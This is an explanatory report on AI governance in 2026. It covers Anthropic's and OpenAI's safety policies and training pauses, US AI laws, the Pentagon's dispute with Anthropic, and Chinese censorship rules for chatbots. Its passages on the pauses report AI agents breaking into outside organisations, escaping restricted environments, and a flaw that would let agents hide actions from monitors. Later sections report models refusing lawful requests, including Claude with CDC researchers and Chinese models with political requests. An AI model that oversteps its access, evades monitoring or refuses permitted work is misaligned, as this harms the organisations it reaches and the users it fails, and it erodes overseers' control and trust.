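Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy promises no delay in a close race against a competitor without strong safety measures.

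This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's calculation gives some reason to doubt this, because in it one company's restraint still reduces the danger. But Anthropic's argument depends on the remaining companies being less careful, which Gan does not assume. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

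The policy refers to other developers, several of them American, so ordinary competition is the more direct explanation, but governments also played a part. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and a shift in government policy towards competitiveness. It had hoped that governments would eventually help provide, or require, safeguards that one company could not achieve alone. It also cited RAND's judgement that nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies. If the old policy had eventually required that level of protection, the threat from foreign intelligence services would have made the requirement impossible to meet.

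Some of the reasons were unrelated to competition. Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished.

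Anthropic had already narrowed one of its commitments in May 2025, when it first activated its third level of safeguards. Its rules for protecting models at that level had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded theft by any insider recruited by a state and by other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the misuse it feared was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a stolen model. Rivalry is a poor explanation for this change, because fear of China would be a reason to strengthen protection against spies.

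People disagree about whether the 2023 promise was ever unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic staff had described the policy as binding. Readers could have noticed the exception in the policy, but they also had good reason to believe what employees told them.

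In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company for giving up firm commitments, but thinks breaking them officially now is better than breaking them silently later. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Weaker promises did not stop OpenAI from pausing some of its training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended part of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That overhead slows development, and OpenAI accepted it while its competitors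 were close behind.

Anthropic also paused some work after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company announced that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It did so without waiting for a competitor to pause, although its February 2026 policy no longer required it to pause alone.

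OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached this level and needed stronger safeguards, and it began releasing Astra within days. The framework allows this because the promise to halt leaves OpenAI to judge when the safeguards are adequate.

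Later that month, Trump rejected a slowdown, citing China, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Within days, OpenAI still stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

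In October, outside reviewers from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further problems, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

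OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as a model the company had held back. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage of deployment. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

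These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always wins, though the companies gave up fairly little by making them. Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead over China. The companies also stopped only after something had gone wrong, when continuing could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Visible accidents can evidently outweigh the pressure to hurry for a while, but the pauses don't show that a developer would give up months of progress to prevent a disaster when there are no warning signs yet.

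The federal government became more cautious in June 2026 for a similar reason, and its changes included an order on voluntary testing before release. Klare attributes the shift partly to models that had bypassed their restrictions and to Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, warned that China might be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. That possibility made rivalry a reason to find and repair weaknesses sooner.

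### New laws, and what has changed since October

American states have also kept adding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the tech industry group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warnings.

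The new laws are weaker than legislators first wanted, but stronger than the rules that existed before. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the act that replaced it mostly requires disclosure. New York's governor also had her state's bill rewritten to resemble California's act. The laws have still had some effect on developers. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California's act and the EU's code.

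The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to override these laws. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

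Proposals for the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, have changed accordingly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed that the bill override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

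Trump's attempts to override state law have not become statutes. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At that debate, the head of CCIA agreed with a privacy advocate and a Republican legislator from Utah that AI needs more oversight, but they disagreed about who should provide it. If Trump vetoed Trahan's bill, Democrats would need Republican votes to override him, since they will hold about 60% of the House and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds required in each.

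## What happens when a military wants AI quickly and without limits?

Congress and the states write rules for every AI company, but a government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a single one, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic took it to two courts, which put emails, deadlines and contract terms on the public record.

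### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting a model to reliably do what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have been thinking partly of agreement among Pentagon offices. But he also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove.

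Hegseth wanted the military to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work, so new Pentagon contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

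These orders cover very different kinds of work. One project gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models through the website GenAI.mil. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth's memo was a written order from the head of a ministry, and in it he gave rivalry as his reason for haste. He named no country, but he wrote of an "AI arms race" and of staying ahead of adversaries. The memo is therefore much better evidence of geopolitical pressure than a company's remark about China, although it doesn't show how far his staff carried out the order.

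### How long testing takes

Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts when a developer releases a model to the public, after the developer has run its own tests, so it limits the military's checks. Those checks matter because developers test mainly for ordinary customers, but the Pentagon needs to know whether a model works on classified networks, with military data, and when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

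Thirty days may be plenty of time to test a tool that summarises personnel rules, but far too little for one that recommends targets. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and one tester later told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Developers have cut their testing times since then, so 30 days is not unusual by commercial standards. But Hegseth set the same deadline for every use. He also made speed a criterion for choosing suppliers, so a company that asks for more time risks losing the contract.

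Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent testers. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions and to report to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors, which he expected to save about $300 million a year. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests, so the cut mainly removed people who could question their results. Hegseth justified the cut as an efficiency measure, so it is weaker evidence of geopolitical pressure than the January memo.

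Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in January 2026. He said that the department would treat barriers in areas including "test and evaluation" as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Slow testing can lead to deaths in a war if soldiers have to go without a useful tool, but so can a tool that fails in use. The memo gives no estimate of either danger.

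The American lead over China would allow the Pentagon more than a month to test a new model. If Chinese developers take seven months to match an American model and the Pentagon tests it for three, soldiers would still get it about four months before China had anything as good. Testing for only one month would raise that margin to six. This assumes that the Chinese military gets new models no earlier than the Chinese public does, which nobody outside China can confirm.

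### Two limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

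Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the Pentagon. Its military usage policy allowed uses including offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would attack people without a human approving each attack.

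Amodei defended Anthropic's two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

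On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from specified government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the government would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while also claiming it was too important to do without.

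Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any dealings with Anthropic. The formal finding followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo from Michael. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

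### One dispute, two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers "any person" and adds the word "manipulate".

Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first law on 27 August. By then the government had given up its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access a model after the military had installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo attributed largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon was free to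 choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under FASCSA. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports the majority's central point that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the military could not be expected to keep using an old one forever. They held that this counted as a risk of manipulation, even if Anthropic had "noble intentions".

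| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Acceptable, because speed mattered and Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation overturned | Designation upheld |

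The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about the Pentagon's reasons. Lin's account of those reasons is more convincing because she could point to what officials wrote at the time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis, also notes that the appeals court gave little weight to the Pentagon's continued use of Claude Gov after calling the company a risk.

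The appeals court gave some weight to two incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. But Lin's order records that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation abroad.

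Rivalry between states explains the January deadline better than it explains the treatment of Anthropic. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, but neither claimed that a foreign power had influenced it. The war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, did affect the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation partly because the United States was in "an active military conflict".

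On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, Law360, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not announced a decision by late November.

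For now the designation stands, though its reach is unclear. Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not published the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the military did not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic forbids its use for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits he described are broader than the two that both courts described.

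### Contract limits and trained refusals

Much of the argument in court mixed up what Anthropic's contract forbade with what Claude would refuse to do. Lin's order keeps them apart by describing three layers of protection:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some requests | A separate model, trained for national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes step in | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
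| Usage policy | A longer list of forbidden uses | Few restrictions, including the two disputed limits |

The two limits existed only in the usage policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude Gov to do. If an officer had used it for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out, and if it had, it could only have complained, sued or ended the agreement.

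A trained refusal is different because it can stop a task halfway, as happened at the CDC. That is closer to the failure that worried the appeals judges. But accepting "any lawful use" would not have removed the danger, because a supplier can sign that clause and still deliver a model that refuses. Government lawyers conceded this when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

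No public evidence shows that any developer retrained a model because of the January memo or the designation. The clearest known change predates both. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said these models refuse less often when working with classified information. The military had therefore obtained a model with weaker refusals by asking for one, months before it threatened anyone. This lowered a safeguard, but because Anthropic disclosed the difference, it was not a breach of model integrity.

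In the CDC case, Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's scientists, but it is unclear from the order whether this meant new training, a different model or a change in the surrounding software. Outsiders would find it even harder to detect changes made for secret networks.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, and a year earlier Google had dropped its pledge not to build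 AI for weapons.

OpenAI published some terms of its agreement with the Pentagon, which may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that it would run its own safety filters and that the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that the filters were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo cited in the court record. He was criticising a competitor on the day he lost a customer, so his opinion needs checking against the contract, which is not fully public.

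The published wording supports part of his criticism. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applied whether or not the law allowed it. OpenAI's limit applies only where law or policy already requires human control, so it adds little to the rules the Pentagon must follow. OpenAI's filters could matter more because, unlike a contract, they can block a request, but it is unknown whether they have ever blocked one from the military.

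Not all of these companies necessarily gave way to threats. xAI had never been known for strict usage rules, and a developer that doesn't object to a military use has no concession to make. The contracts also brought money and prestige at a rival's expense. Anthropic's own concession is better documented. It dropped most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, when the only pressure was the prospect of more work.

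### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

The Pentagon has good reasons to distrust a tool that its supplier may restrict. Commanders plan around the equipment they have, and it is hard to plan around a weapon that works only when a company approves. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer who has minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company's approval, though Anthropic could see the arrangement as flexible.

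Another question is who should have the authority to limit military AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, assess this problem in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the government depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thinks Congress should set the limits by law.

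This argument justifies the Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude. To some extent it also justifies keeping Claude out of its contractors' work, because a contractor can build Claude into a system that soldiers rely on. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" was safer than examining each contractor's use separately. But Hegseth's first announcement banned all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to the military. Lin found that § 3252 did not give him the power to do that.

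The Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour is also an argument against its own deadline. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware. Two of the appeals judges had made a similar point in May, when one of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If models are that opaque, the department needs more time to test each one, whoever supplies it. In January Hegseth told his staff to accept imperfect alignment, but two months later Michael's memo cited hidden biases and unpredictable changes in behaviour as reasons to exclude a supplier.

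Anthropic's supporters argue that punishing a supplier for its limits will discourage others from setting any. In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk reports. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation of its own.

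A supplier is likely to think hard before refusing a military's demands if it expects the refusal to cost far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's military agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, more than ten times that amount, because contractors and other customers would leave too. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted it with concerns.

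These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, made to persuade a judge, and the worst did not happen. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. In November investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading, and it had kept both limits. So a rich company with many other customers can resist this kind of pressure. A start-up that depends on the Pentagon probably could not, and it might never set a limit. Nobody would then see a refusal or a lawsuit, so the effect the former officials fear is very hard to measure.

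Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a wider problem with the appeals court's reading. Almost any supplier can affect how its product works. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, and a cloud company might cut off a customer that doesn't pay. If that ability alone makes a company a supply-chain risk, officials can choose which companies to punish.

### The June memorandum

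On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump tried to settle the question of control for all suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also directs them to buy from several suppliers, so that losing one would do less damage.

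Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects model integrity, since a supplier that secretly replaced a military model with one that behaved differently would break the rule, whatever its motive. But the rule protects only the government and not the public, because officials and the supplier can keep an approved change secret.

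NSPM-11 is also stricter about testing than Hegseth's January memo. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods. It also calls for a test range for national security AI if Congress funds it. Because the president issued NSPM-11, it should take priority over Hegseth's memo where the two conflict. However, officials may classify the testing methods, and no deadline requires anyone to finish testing before a model goes into use.

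The rule on uncooperative suppliers is vague. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its introduction to the essay by Nguyen and Horowitz, takes the rule to cover companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The text does not clearly go that far. It forbids companies to have the ability to switch off or alter a system, which Anthropic's contractual limits did not give it. A cautious supplier would probably still assume the broader meaning, since the dispute with Anthropic was the obvious background.

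Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, sees more continuity than change. He supports the emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that this White House will respect the legal limits it cites.

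Horowitz's summary leaves out one fairly clear change. NSPM-11 cancelled Biden's memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses, including removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias but has no comparable list, though a classified annex may contain one.

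### Rules for autonomous weapons

Once a supplier accepts "any lawful use", the remaining limits on autonomous weapons come from the law and the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many systems, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress because it is not a statute. The wording of the January memo might also allow the Barrier Removal Board to waive parts of it.

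NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by late November. An update could clarify the rules as well as loosen them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for revising the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Anthropic and the Pentagon had the same difficulty, since a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" means little until both sides agree on how much a human must do.

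Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September without waiting for the new rules. The project is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army plans to speed up its work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles so that units have them by the 2028 financial year.

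The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise not to declare any system ready "on paper" and to choose which ones to keep based on how they perform in exercises and combat. That is a demanding test of whether a weapon works, but it is dangerous to discover in combat that a weapon attacks the wrong people. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that their letter of 19 October gives no starting date for operational testing.

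A Senate bill would create a similar command and let it run its own operational tests. The officers who wanted the weapons would also judge whether the weapons were ready. Marshal Nedelin was in the same position before the R-16 disaster in 1960.

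## How do governments shape what models say about politics?

In the same January 2026 memo that demanded models without usage limits, Hegseth told officials to avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. By then the US government had spent about six months trying to influence the political content of the models it buys. China has regulated the political content of chatbots since 2023, and its rules apply to any company that offers one to the Chinese public. A government can also influence a model indirectly, through the public text its developer collects.

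### China's rules, from law to launch

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe the Measures as an extension of the country's older system of online censorship. The state makes companies responsible for keeping forbidden content off their services, and can fine or close those that fail.

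Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It also forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. An engineer can't tell from these phrases which questions a model should refuse, so in February 2024 a national standards committee published a technical standard with numerical requirements. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

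| Part of the system | What the 2024 standard requires |
|---|---|
| Training data | Reject any source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 forbidden terms |
| General test | At least 2,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with a refusal rate of 95% or more |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with a refusal rate of 5% or less |

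A model that refuses to discuss China at all would fail the last requirement. It should answer some questions about China's political system and history, so the developer has to teach it acceptable answers as well as refusals.

A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before launch. Pan and Xu report that 238 services did so in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an article from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer does not have to register a model it publishes only for foreigners to download, but training a separate version for them would cost extra.

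### Where compliance enters a model

A developer can leave sensitive material out of the training data, train the model to refuse or to give the official position, or put a filter on its servers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), quoted by Pan and Xu, reported that during its campaign from April to July 2025, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies got better at filtering out political and pornographic content.

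The difference matters to foreign users because someone who downloads a model gets the effects of its training but not the server's filter. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's own service to ask DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had suppressed articles. Twelve topics produced no reply, and for four of these the server returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". On another 72, about 11%, the model mentioned the topic in the reasoning it writes out before answering, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

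Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The comparison is imperfect because those topics had nothing to do with China, and because an answer that discussed a topic in different words would count as an omission. Qiu and colleagues also could not tell whether the model or a later step in DeepSeek's service dropped the topic.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek's R1 by running the downloaded weights without any outside filter. The researchers asked R1 to write software for various organisations, including Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused in 45% of the Falun Gong cases, while Western models almost always wrote the code. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied only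 that it could not help. Because there was no outside filter, these refusals must have come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases as R1, and often more extreme ones. This kind of training, called distillation, can therefore pass political biases from one model to another, even to one that began as an American model. But people who have a model's weights can also train the biases out. The American company Perplexity released a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

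### How much more do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time.

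The gap in accuracy was smaller. About 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' output was completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

These gaps could have causes other than censorship law. Chinese models might have been less capable, or might have learned from text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive topics, on which the Chinese models refused far less often and the gap narrowed. When they also asked the questions in English, refusals fell, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models, so Chinese training text cannot explain the whole gap.

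ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This would be expected if the rules caused the refusals, but a single model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a causal link. CEIAS gives their range of refusal rates for Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM, the model most relevant to this question.

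In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested political sensitivity more precisely by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Neither general caution nor a lack of ability can explain why the same model would help with a petition in Canada but refuse the same petition in China.

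The Chinese models also refused more requests to organise people in support of a government (54%) than requests to criticise one without organising anybody (42%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. The models loosely follow this pattern, but they refuse more requests for criticism alone than it would predict.

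In a separate test, three of the four models could tell the difference when asked, correctly classifying 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because they could be punished if a model answers a forbidden question, but face few consequences if it refuses a permitted one. The official standard's limit on refusals should discourage this, but only for questions on the developer's own list.

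The four American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of the requests set there and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Chinese law does not bind their developers, so something else must explain these refusals, perhaps concern for a user who could be arrested for organising a petition in China. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the Chinese models' whole 62-point gap to regulation.

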